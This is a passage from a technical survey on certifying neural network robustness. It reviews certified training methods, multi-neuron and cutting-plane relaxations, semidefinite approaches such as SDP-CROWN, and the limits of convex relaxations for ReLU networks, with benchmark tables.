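| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

hBox bounds unstable neurons with horizontal lines but treats stable neurons and weighted sums exactly. Interval propagation also came first in four of five other combinations of dataset and network. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and interval propagation certified 40.4%.

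Jovanović and colleagues proved that, with a perfect optimiser, training with a relaxation that is always tighter than another could not give worse results. On any given network, the tighter relaxation certifies every image that the looser one does, so the best network for the tighter relaxation must be at least as good. hBox is always tighter than interval propagation and still did worse, so gradient descent must be failing to find the good networks.

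### Why tight bounds are hard to train on

Their explanation has two parts, corresponding to the table's middle columns. The first is discontinuity. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and one adjustable weight w:

ReLU(x + w) + 1

For every w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. If w is slightly below zero, the neuron's interval is mostly negative, so CROWN uses slope 0 and proves a lower bound of 1. If w is slightly above zero, CROWN uses slope 1 and proves a lower bound of only w, which is close to 0. The bound jumps by almost 1 although the network has hardly changed. The gradient at w = 0.01 does not reflect the much better bound just below w = 0. In a large network, any unstable neuron can cause such a jump.

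The second part is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues moved the first layer's weights by an amount δ in a fixed direction. With interval propagation, the output bounds are piecewise linear in δ. With CROWN or parallel lines, they are ratios of polynomials, because each upper line contains the fraction u/(u − l), and these fractions multiply from layer to layer. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the worst-case degree is 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. Parallel lines never cause jumps, so Jovanović and colleagues attribute their poor result in the table to sensitivity.

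A more controlled experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about discontinuity than the table of five methods, which cannot separate these causes. It starts from interval propagation and deliberately widens every interval before each ReLU layer. One version moves both ends outward by a constant 2. The others move them by a varying amount of at most 2 that jumps as the weights change, so they are tighter but discontinuous. The discontinuous version with the fewest jumps certified 78.3% of images, compared with 73.4% for the constant one, so tightness helped in that case. With 100 times as many jumps it certified 68.0%, and with 1,000 times as many it certified 11.3%, about the score of a classifier that always gives the same digit.

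The authors also tried to fix the tighter relaxations' problems by modifying them. Removing one problem usually made another worse, and training with a modified relaxation never produced better networks than training with interval propagation.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, kept the relaxation but replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over small random shifts of those weights. In the example above, about half of the random shifts around w = 0 give a bound of 1 and the rest give a bound near 0, so the average is about 0.5 and changes gradually as w moves. They proved that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable, as long as the original does not grow too fast, and that its local optima are less sharp.

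The noise can be too weak or too strong. On a small convolutional network, a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss almost completely.

Their first method estimates the gradient of the averaged loss by evaluating the bound for 256 randomly shifted copies of the network. All networks were certified by the same complete verifier, so the comparison doesn't depend on the relaxation used in training. The certified accuracies for a network with three layers, in per cent, were:

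| Dataset and radius | Intervals, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 22.19 |

Smoothing lets the tighter relaxation outperform interval propagation at small perturbation radii, but interval propagation still does better at large ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, smoothing made DeepPoly's results slightly worse. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require the stronger restriction that loose bounds impose on a network.

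The method also works with relaxations that have no usable gradient. On a very small MNIST network, training using α-CROWN with one step of slope optimisation gave 85.15% certified accuracy, compared with 85.00% for DeepPoly and 82.46% for interval propagation with ordinary gradients.

A second method averages ordinary gradients at two shifted copies and is up to 40 times faster. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%. Interval propagation reached 45.36% on this network, so the tighter relaxation was better even without smoothing. The paradox is therefore common but not universal. Training the seven-layer network that most recent work uses was infeasible because computing DeepPoly bounds at every step took too long.

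### Certified accuracy and its price

Most leading methods for box-shaped input sets keep interval propagation but weaken its penalty. SABR runs an attack, then applies interval bounds only to a small box around the point the attack finds. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the interval loss. These losses no longer bound the worst case, but the certificates remain sound because a verifier checks the trained network on the whole box.

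Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, trained one seven-layer convolutional architecture with all these methods and tuned each of them carefully. With ordinary training the network classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With robust training the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training | Radius | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
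|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| Interval propagation | 2/255 | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| Interval propagation | 8/255 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

The zeros are based on few images. Mao and colleagues stopped after the verifier, which splits the problem into cases, certified none of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. Still, the verifier clearly cannot certify large adversarially trained networks, even though the convex relaxation barrier does not limit it.

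Training with interval bounds nearly eliminates the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. At 2/255 the gap is only 0.11 percentage points, but the network loses almost 24 points of ordinary accuracy. MTL-IBP leaves a gap of more than 3 points but is better in every other column. A small gap is useful only if the network still classifies well, and the best certified accuracy comes from networks that are somewhat harder to verify.

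At 8/255, the newer methods have gained little in certified accuracy. Interval propagation, a method from 2018, reaches 35.28% when carefully tuned, and MTL-IBP reaches 35.41%. MTL-IBP improves more on unaltered images, where it scores 54.28% compared with 48.51% for interval propagation, but this is still 37 points below ordinary training.

Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered images more for some tasks than for others. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the network with the best certified accuracy in the benchmark (93.95%) classifies 98.56% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 99.50% after ordinary training. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset of small photographs, the best certified accuracy at ε = 1/255 is 27.73%, and accuracy on unaltered images falls from 47.96% with ordinary training to 35.97%.

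Mao and colleagues also found that more of the neurons in certified networks output zero. This fits the idea that certified training makes a network easier to bound by making it use fewer neurons, although a neuron that is inactive on one image need not be stable over the whole box.

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tries to recover some of the accuracy lost in certified training by using an adversarially trained network as a teacher. Such networks classify well but are hard to verify. The method adds a penalty to the usual certified training when the new network's last hidden layer differs from the teacher's. This significantly improved the trade-off between certified and ordinary accuracy, and the resulting networks far surpassed their teachers in certified robustness. De Palma nevertheless describes the ordinary accuracy of the best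 certified networks as "still far from ideal".

Melis and colleagues train the new network to match the teacher's output probabilities instead of its hidden layer. The network receives an adversarial example and must match the teacher's prediction for the unaltered image, while interval bounds provide the rest of the loss. Under identical conditions, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over matching the hidden layer.

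## Constraints that tie several neurons or inputs together

Certified training changes the network to suit the relaxation. If the network is already fixed, the verifier needs a tighter relaxation instead. The proof of the barrier assumes that the verifier relaxes each neuron separately and knows only the interval containing that neuron's input, so a verifier that uses more information can prove tighter bounds than the barrier allows.

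### One neuron and all its inputs

A single ReLU can compute the larger of two numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

When both inputs range from 0 to 1, the output's true maximum is 1. The neuron receives y = x₁ − x₂, which lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle relaxation gives z ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The resulting upper bound on the output is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

At that corner the neuron receives 0 and should output 0, but the triangle allows 0.5. The triangle contains the point (y, z) = (0, 0.5) because it is the average of two points on the ReLU's graph, (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Only the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce those values of y, and their average is (0.5, 0.5), the centre of the square. Since y is also 0 at the corner, the triangle allows the same output there.

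A tighter relaxation takes the convex hull of all triples (x₁, x₂, z) instead of all pairs (y, z). This adds two upper limits:

z ≤ x₁

z ≤ 1 − x₂

The first holds because x₂ is never negative, and the second because x₁ is never above 1. The second also gives x₂ + z ≤ 1, so the bound is now exact.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* lists the inequalities that describe this hull for a neuron with any number of inputs in a box. To write them down, let rᵢ run from 0 to 1 as input i moves from the end of its range that makes y smallest to the end that makes y largest, and let cᵢ be the resulting change in y. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of y when the inputs in I are at r = 0 and all others are at r = 1. Each upper limit comes from a set I and one further input m such that ℓ(I) is at least 0 but adding m to the set makes it negative:

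z ≤ Σ cᵢrᵢ + ℓ(I)rₘ, where the sum runs over the inputs in I

The right-hand side is never negative, so the inequality holds when the neuron outputs 0. When the neuron is active, z equals y, and y is largest if every input outside I and m is at r = 1. Therefore

y ≤ Σ cᵢrᵢ + ℓ(I)rₘ + ℓ(I ∪ {m})(1 − rₘ)

and the last term is never positive, so dropping it leaves a valid limit.

The number of these inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A neuron with 20 inputs can have up to 1,847,560 of them, but a verifier doesn't have to list them all. Given a relaxed solution, it can sort the inputs by rᵢ and add them to I, smallest first, until the next one would make ℓ(I) negative. That next input is m, and the resulting inequality is the tightest one at this solution. For max(x₁, x₂), the triangle's worst point has r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, so the procedure puts the second input into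 I and returns z ≤ 1 − x₂. A more careful version takes time proportional to the number of inputs, so a verifier can solve the whole relaxation in polynomial time.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* still calls this a single-neuron relaxation, because each inequality contains the output of only one neuron in its layer. The barrier does not apply to it, since the inequalities also contain the separate outputs of the previous layer. Anderson and colleagues had earlier described the same hull using one auxiliary variable per neuron, but it was unclear how to use their version in bound propagation.

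The paper builds two verifiers from these inequalities. OptC2V solves the linear program with triangles, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron, and repeats this three times. FastC2V starts with an ordinary backward pass, then runs forward through the relaxed network to recover the neuron values behind the bound. Wherever those values violate one of the new inequalities, it replaces the neuron's upper line with that inequality and runs the backward pass again. The table gives the number of images that each method verified out of the first 1,000 test images. The full relaxation computes every interval by linear programming, so its column is the barrier itself:

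| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Full relaxation | OptC2V | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 482 |

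FastC2V verified more images than the full relaxation on six of the seven networks in the experiment and was much faster. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, it took 57 seconds per image, compared with 2,825 for the full relaxation. One well-chosen upper limit per neuron can therefore verify more images than exact optimisation over triangles. OptC2V verified roughly twice as many images as the full relaxation on the first network, but about half of the images still had neither an attack nor a proof.

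These inequalities do not tighten the relaxation of the running example h. Its whole gap comes from the last neuron, ReLU(x₁), which has a single input, and for a single input the list contains only the triangle's upper edge.

### Several neurons in the same layer

The missing information in h is a relation between neurons. With z₁, z₂ and z₄ as the outputs of its three unstable neurons,

h = (z₁ + z₂ − z₄) − x₁ + 0.25

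so the inequality

z₁ + z₂ − z₄ ≥ x₁

is enough to prove the true minimum of 0.25. It follows from the stronger constraint z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2z₄ that closed the gap earlier, together with z₄ ≥ x₁. We found that constraint by inspecting the weights. A verifier needs a procedure that works on any network.

The first such procedure for groups of ReLUs was k-ReLU, which Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, presented in 2019. It takes k neurons of one layer and looks for limits on combinations of their inputs. The DeepPoly example has a suitable pair in its first layer, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Separately, y₁ and y₂ each range over [−2, 2], but together they always satisfy |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2. For any ReLU, 2z − y = |y|, so this limit becomes a linear constraint on the outputs:

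2z₁ + 2z₂ − y₁ − y₂ ≤ 2

Singh and colleagues use the constraint on a network that outputs z₁ + 2z₂. The triangles alone bound this output by 5, and adding the constraint lowers the bound to 4, the true maximum. In the original DeepPoly example, the same constraint lowers the bound from 5.5 to 5, which is also exact.

For a general group of k neurons, the method bounds every sum of the neurons' inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. That gives 3ᵏ − 1 bounds, or 26 for a group of three. It then cuts the region inside these bounds into up to 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons. The ReLUs are linear on each piece, and the convex hull of all the pieces gives the joint constraints.

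Treating a whole layer as one group would be the most precise, but the number of pieces doubles with each neuron, and the computation needed for each hull can also grow exponentially. Singh and colleagues compute exact hulls for groups of two or three neurons. For a group of five, they combine the constraints from all ten subsets of three. They group neurons with large triangles together, assuming these have the most precision to gain.

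On the first 100 test images for a small convolutional MNIST network, the verifier kPoly certified 20 images with triangles and 35 with joint constraints. Choosing the groups at random still certified 34, so the grouping rule mattered little. Larger comparisons also favor joint constraints, but they isolate the effect less well. On the MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, kPoly verified 506 images and DeepPoly 259, but kPoly also encoded one layer exactly. On a CIFAR-10 network that Wong had trained against the relaxation, the count rose only from 243 with DeepPoly to 245 with kPoly, out of 290, perhaps because such training leaves little gap to close.

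Exact hulls take so much computation that a verifier can process only a limited number of groups. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with approximate hulls that can be computed in polynomial time even in the worst case. The method splits a group's inputs one neuron at a time, bounds the activation functions on each part, and reassembles the results in a higher dimension. This lets it process up to 100 times as many groups, usually of three to five neurons, and lets the groups overlap. It also extends joint constraints to sigmoid, tanh and max pooling. The paper reports verifying up to 14% more images than earlier work on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks. It also reports verifying a driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes.

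Both methods usually restrict the coefficients to −1, 0 and 1, which removes the whole benefit on h. The weights of h make y₁ + y₂ equal to 2y₄, and expressing this needs a coefficient of 2. All 26 limits for the three unstable neurons allow y₁ = y₂ = 0 with either y₄ = 1 or y₄ = −1. The correct outputs are 0, 0, 1 in the first case and 0, 0, 0 in the second. Averaging the two cases gives the impossible point from before, in which the last neuron receives 0 and outputs 0.5. That point is therefore in the group's convex hull, so the bound stays at −0.25.

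### Joint constraints for a few selected neurons

A verifier can also put more effort into fewer groups. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) select two or three neurons from one layer and generate joint constraints only for them. They choose these neurons by adapting a rule that verifiers use to decide which neuron to split, because a neuron worth splitting probably has too loose a relaxation.

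Each constraint combines the differences between the neurons' outputs and their bounding lines, again with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. The coefficients and slopes determine the constraint's direction, and the method then looks for the best constant. To do this, it bounds the expression separately for each combination of active and inactive neurons in the group and keeps the weakest bound, which holds for every combination.

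This version can find the inequality that h needs. If the lower lines of its three unstable neurons have slope 1, one of the possible combinations is

(z₁ − y₁) + (z₂ − y₂) − (z₄ − y₄) ≥ constant

Checking the eight combinations of states shows that the constant can be 0. Since y₁ + y₂ − y₄ = x₁, this gives z₁ + z₂ − z₄ ≥ x₁. The previous method failed with the same coefficients, but here the verifier derives the constant using the network's weights instead of 26 precomputed limits on the inputs.

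Shmuel and Katz added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness questions about fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per question. Marabou solved 202 questions with DeepPoly as its initial bounding method, 301 with joint constraints for selected neurons, and 94 with joint constraints for nearly all neurons. Computing that many constraints used up the time Marabou needed for the rest of the proof.

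The gain varied between networks. One with eight layers of 100 neurons accounted for 65 of the 99 additional answers, and another had none. On a network that multiplies neurons together, using constraints for nearly all neurons worked best and solved all 36 questions, while the selective method solved 29. The baseline used DeepPoly's fixed slopes, so the experiment does not show how much selected constraints would add to a verifier that already optimises its slopes.

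### Cutting planes from any layer

All the constraints so far involve one layer or two neighbouring ones. Integer programming offers a more general source. An exact formulation of the network gives each unstable neuron a state variable s, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

z ≤ us

z ≤ y − l(1 − s)

together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y. If s may take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints are equivalent to the triangle. A cutting plane, or cut, is an additional linear inequality that every solution with whole-number states satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. It can contain inputs, outputs and states of neurons anywhere in the network.

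GCP-CROWN, the method of *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, gives each cut its own multiplier and includes it in the backward pass. For h, we can treat z₁ + z₂ − z₄ ≥ x₁ as a cut. Subtracting it from the margin with a multiplier of 1 leaves

h − (z₁ + z₂ − z₄ − x₁) = 0.25

Every neuron cancels, so the verifier does not have to relax anything.

To find cuts automatically, the method runs the commercial solver CPLEX with its case splitting switched off. The idea came from observing that general-purpose solvers, though slow overall, sometimes proved a property with almost no splitting because their cuts, which often linked several layers, were so effective. CPLEX searches for cuts on the CPU while bound propagation runs on the GPU and adds new cuts as they arrive. If none arrive, the verifier continues as β-CROWN, the split-handling method from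 *Beta-CROWN*.

Since the two methods share their code, comparing them isolates the effect of the cuts. On a standard set of 100 problems about a CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases on average and took 118 seconds. With cuts, the averages fell to about 2,600 cases and 4 seconds. The gains were smaller on seven harder networks, most of which had adversarial training. These are the shares of images verified on four of them, in per cent, for box-shaped input sets:

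| Network | PRIMA | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 44.5 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 38.0 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 41.5 | 44.0 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 37.5 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 53.0 |

Across all seven networks, cuts added between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. β-CROWN also splits the problem into cases and PRIMA does not, so PRIMA's lower figures do not mean that its relaxation is weaker than β-CROWN's.

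This source of cuts dries up on large networks, where CPLEX may not return any before the time limit. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, take cuts from the verifier's own search instead. Suppose it has proved the property for all inputs that leave neurons 1 and 3 both inactive. Any remaining counterexample must activate at least one of them, so the verifier can add

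s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1

to every other case. Some allowed inputs violate this inequality, unlike the earlier constraints in this section. That is harmless for the proof because the verifier has already shown those inputs to be safe. With such cuts, however, the computed number is a lower bound only on the margin of the inputs still in question.

A cut that involves fewer neurons excludes more cases. The BICCOS method therefore scores how much each neuron contributed to a completed proof and tries to drop the least influential ones. If the proof still works when only neuron 3 is assumed inactive, the cut becomes s₃ = 1, which fixes neuron 3 as active in all remaining cases. BICCOS also searches many shallow trees of cases before the main search, only to collect cuts. Zhou and colleagues report hundreds of useful cuts per problem, including on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks that were too large for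 the solver-based version.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Instead of searching for individual linear constraints, a verifier can relate all pairs of neurons at once through their products. A ReLU satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) = 0

and these three conditions describe it exactly. A semidefinite relaxation introduces a new variable for every product of two quantities in the network, such as z₁z₂ or x₁z₄, which makes the third condition linear. The products of real numbers form a matrix that is positive semidefinite, meaning that the implied square of any weighted sum is never negative. The relaxation keeps this condition but no longer requires the matrix to come from a single set of neuron values.

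Any matrix that meets the condition is an average of the product matrices of several assignments of values to the neurons. A relaxed solution can therefore mix assignments that satisfy the constraints only on average. But the relaxation covers the relations between every pair of neurons, including pairs in different layers.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, developed this approach for arbitrary ReLU networks. They found it tighter than earlier relaxations and obtained useful guarantees for three networks trained without taking the relaxation into account. On max(x₁, x₂) with inputs from 0 to 1, the semidefinite bound is (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21, which lies between the triangle relaxation's 1.5 and the true maximum of 1.

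As Salman and colleagues pointed out, it can also be looser than the full relaxation, and a single neuron is enough to show why. Because z² = yz, a ReLU satisfies (z − y/2)² = y²/4. The relaxation limits y² by (l + u)y − lu, which is a way to state that y lies in [l, u], and so

(z − y/2)² ≤ ((l + u)y − lu)/4

On [−1, 1], the semidefinite program gives z ≤ (y + 1)/2, the upper edge of the triangle. On [−1, 3], it allows z to reach 0.87 at y = 0, while the triangle allows at most 0.75. Adding the triangle's upper edge to the semidefinite program removes this weakness.

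The basic semidefinite relaxation does not help with h either. It allows an equal mixture of two assignments, one with x₁ = 1 and z₄ = 1, the other with x₁ = −1 and z₄ = 0, where x₂, z₁ and z₂ are 0 in both. In the first assignment y₁ is 1, so z₁ should also be 1, but the relaxation requires z₁ ≥ y₁ only on average, and the average of y₁ is 0. The mixture gives the same impossible point as before, and the bound is −0.25. Batten and colleagues, among others, have tightened semidefinite relaxations by adding linear cuts.

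Computing time is the larger obstacle, because a layer with n neurons requires about n² product variables and solving times grow roughly with the cube of the network's size. Even specialised solvers become impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. On all seven networks in the cutting-plane experiment, the semidefinite solver SDP-FO took more than 20 hours per image and verified fewer images than GCP-CROWN. Linear cuts combined with case splits have therefore been the better use of computing power for box-shaped input sets.

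### Euclidean perturbations

The comparison changes when the attacker can move the input anywhere within a Euclidean ball, because intervals can then enclose a region much larger than the one the attacker can reach. Bound propagation accounts for the ball in its final step, but it still draws each neuron's bounding lines over an interval.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, illustrate the effect with the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the disc of radius 1 around the origin. Its true minimum is −√2, about −1.41. Each neuron has the interval [−1, 1], so bound propagation uses the upper lines and obtains

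−(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1

which falls to −1.71 on the disc. The constant −1 has to cover the corner (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. On the disc, |x₁| + |x₂| never exceeds √2, and a constant of −0.71 is enough. The bound is then −1.41, which is exact. With n neurons instead of two, this correction makes the constant smaller by a factor of √n.

SDP-CROWN derives the constant from a semidefinite relaxation of one layer at a time. Suppose the next layer has given the neurons' outputs coefficients cᵢ, and bound propagation has chosen slopes gᵢ for the linear lower bound. For a ball of radius ρ around the origin, the constant is

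−(λρ² + t²/λ)/2

where t is the length of the vector with entries min(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0). Every positive λ gives a valid bound, and λ = t/ρ gives the best one, −ρt. In the example, c is (−1, −1), g is (−0.5, −0.5) and t is 0.71. The method therefore adds one adjustable number per layer, instead of a table of products, and the verifier can tune it by gradient ascent along with the slopes. For balls with other centres the formula has additional terms and need not be exact.

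The experiments used 200 images per network. These are some of the shares verified, in per cent:

| Network | Radius | α-CROWN | Full relaxation | GCP-CROWN | Lipschitz bound | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 1.5 | 9 | 41 | 29 | 32.5 | 54 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 19.5 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 47 |
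| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 2.5 | too slow | 6 | 47.5 | 63.5 | 72.5 |

On the first network, a full semidefinite relaxation verified 53% of the images, nearly all of those the attack failed to break, while the full linear relaxation verified 9%. This is strong evidence that the single-neuron barrier severely limits verification against Euclidean perturbations. However, the semidefinite solver took about 18 minutes per image and could not handle any of the other networks. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on the last network, which has 65,000 neurons.

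The figures in the Lipschitz column come from multiplying together limits on how much each layer can stretch a change in its input. This crude calculation takes about a second even on the largest network. It beat bound propagation with cuts and case splits on most of the networks because Chiu and colleagues had retrained them all to have small Lipschitz constants, so the test favoured methods that carry a ball from layer to layer.

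### Keeping the shape of the ball

In a 2026 follow-up paper, Chiu and colleagues explain why SDP-CROWN does less well on other networks. They show that SDP-CROWN reduces α-CROWN's geometric loss, which is the looseness from using too large a set of pre-activations. But it can also introduce functional loss, which is the looseness from poor linear bounds over that set.

The remaining geometric loss comes from the weights. A weight matrix turns a ball into a usually tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in another ellipsoid whose axes line up with the individual neurons. For an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide and tilted by 45 degrees, the smallest such enclosure is a circle, which is ten times too wide in the narrow direction. The loss is small in networks with small Lipschitz constants, but in ordinary networks the enclosures can become too large to be useful.

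The functional loss arises because SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from the family that α-CROWN uses for boxes and adjusts only the constant to the smaller set. If the ellipsoid is not centred at zero, a slope outside that family may fit better.

The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, addresses both. It describes the pre-activations directly as the weight matrix applied to the previous layer's set, so the first layer has no geometric loss, and in later layers the weights add none to what earlier layers have accumulated. It also optimises the slopes freely.

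Using the exact image would normally bring back a large semidefinite constraint, which requires a number to be at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the weights. The verifier replaces that eigenvalue with an upper bound that is easier to compute. It rescales the matrix's rows and columns to make the bound as tight as possible, then adds each row's diagonal entry to the absolute values of its other entries and takes the largest sum. In a convolutional layer, most of the off-diagonal entries are zero because two inputs interact only if they appear in the same convolution window, and a GPU can compute the rest in parallel.

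Chiu and colleagues tested the method on five networks that had no Lipschitz training. Two are the small convolutional MNIST networks with ordinary and adversarial training from the study by Salman and colleagues. The table gives the share of images verified, in per cent:

| Network | Radius | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | The same with case splits | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
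| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 42 | 30.5 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 33 | 3.5 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 34.5 | 25 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 9 | 13.5 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

The new method improves on the best earlier method for each network by 17 to 57.5 percentage points without case splits and by 27 to 63.5 with them. The Lipschitz calculation verified no images on any of these networks, so the new method's success no longer depends on that kind of training. Without splits, the new method took 4 to 25 seconds per image, while α-CROWN took two or three.

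In a separate comparison of the bounds themselves, optimising the slopes tightened them, and keeping the affine image tightened them further. The new method's advantage over the older methods grew with the radius. On networks with small Lipschitz constants, all versions of the new method gave almost the same bounds because the simple ball was already nearly tight.

On the three CIFAR-10 networks in the table, the relaxation alone still leaves 15.5% to 24% of the images with neither a proof nor an attack. Case splits reduce this to 11% to 14.5%.

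## What no fixed convex relaxation can do

Joint constraints tighten the bounds but still leave a gap on many networks. Another possible remedy is to replace the network with a different one that computes the same function. Bollig's small network for the larger of two inputs had a gap of 0.5, and a second network for the same function on the same box had none. If every function had a network without a gap, the barrier would come from particular weights, and better training might remove it.

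That second network does not settle the question, because only its lower bound is exact. It outputs

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ + 1) − 1

on the box where x₁ runs from 0.25 to 2.25 and x₂ from −1 to 1. The true maximum is 2.25, but the full relaxation proves an upper bound of only 2.625. A verifier needs this upper bound whenever a margin subtracts the output, so for those margins a gap remains.

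In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which functions can be computed by at least one finite ReLU network for which a given relaxation is precise. They call a relaxation precise for a network if it gives the exact minimum and maximum of the output on every box of allowed inputs. They considered continuous piecewise linear functions, which consist of finitely many linear pieces joined without jumps and are exactly the functions that ReLU networks compute.

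### Functions of one variable

With a single input, even crude relaxations are precise for some network in many cases. The table shows whether every function of a given type has a suitable network:

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | yes | no | no |
| Bound propagation with every lower slope fixed at 0, or every one at 1 | yes | yes | left open |
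| Full relaxation | yes | yes | left open |
| Joint relaxation of a whole layer | yes | yes | yes |

A monotone function never falls, or never rises. To build a rising one, Baader and colleagues add up ramps. A ramp that climbs from 0 to β between a and b and is flat elsewhere takes two nested ReLUs:

β − ReLU(β − β/(b − a) · ReLU(x − a))

The input x appears only once, and the whole expression rises with x, so interval arithmetic maps the ends of an input interval to the ends of the output range. For example, the function that rises at rate 1 from x = 0 to 1 and at rate 3 from x = 1 to 2 is the sum of two ramps. On [0.5, 1.5], the first ramp ranges from 0.5 to 1 and the second from 0 to 1.5. Adding these intervals gives [0.5, 2.5], which is exact because both ramps are lowest at the left end and highest at the right end.

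Interval propagation fails on the convex function |x|, which falls and then rises. On [−1, 2], it bounds ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) by 2 + 1 = 3, although the true maximum is 2. The full relaxation gives the correct maximum. The upper edges of the two triangles, 2(x + 1)/3 and (2 − x)/3, add up to (x + 4)/3, which is at most 2 on the interval. The lower edges add up to |x|.

The same thing happens for every convex function of one variable. The convex hull of its graph is the region between the graph and the chord joining the graph's end points. When we add convex functions, their chords add up to the chord of the sum, so their separate hulls combine to give exactly the hull of the sum. Every convex piecewise linear function is a linear term plus one positively weighted ReLU for each bend, so the full relaxation is precise for it.

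Each of these ReLUs can be active on either side of its bend, as long as the linear term is adjusted to match. For example, |x| also equals −x + 2ReLU(x). A function with n bends has 2ⁿ such networks, and the full relaxation is precise for all of them. With a fixed lower slope of 0, precision depends on which network is chosen. The lower bound on −x + 2ReLU(x) is then −x, which falls to −1 on [−1, 1], although |x| is never negative. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with a tighter relaxation could therefore choose among many more good networks, if the optimisation problems that Jovanović and colleagues found can be overcome.

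### The maximum of two inputs

Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network, however deep or wide, computes even the two-input function max(x₁, x₂) in a way that makes the full relaxation precise. The function's exact range is easy to find, because the maximum rises with both inputs and so takes its extreme values at two opposite corners of the box. The function is also convex, so neither monotonicity nor convexity is enough to guarantee a precise relaxation once there is a second input.

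The proof assumes that a suitable network exists and reduces it to one that is known to fail:

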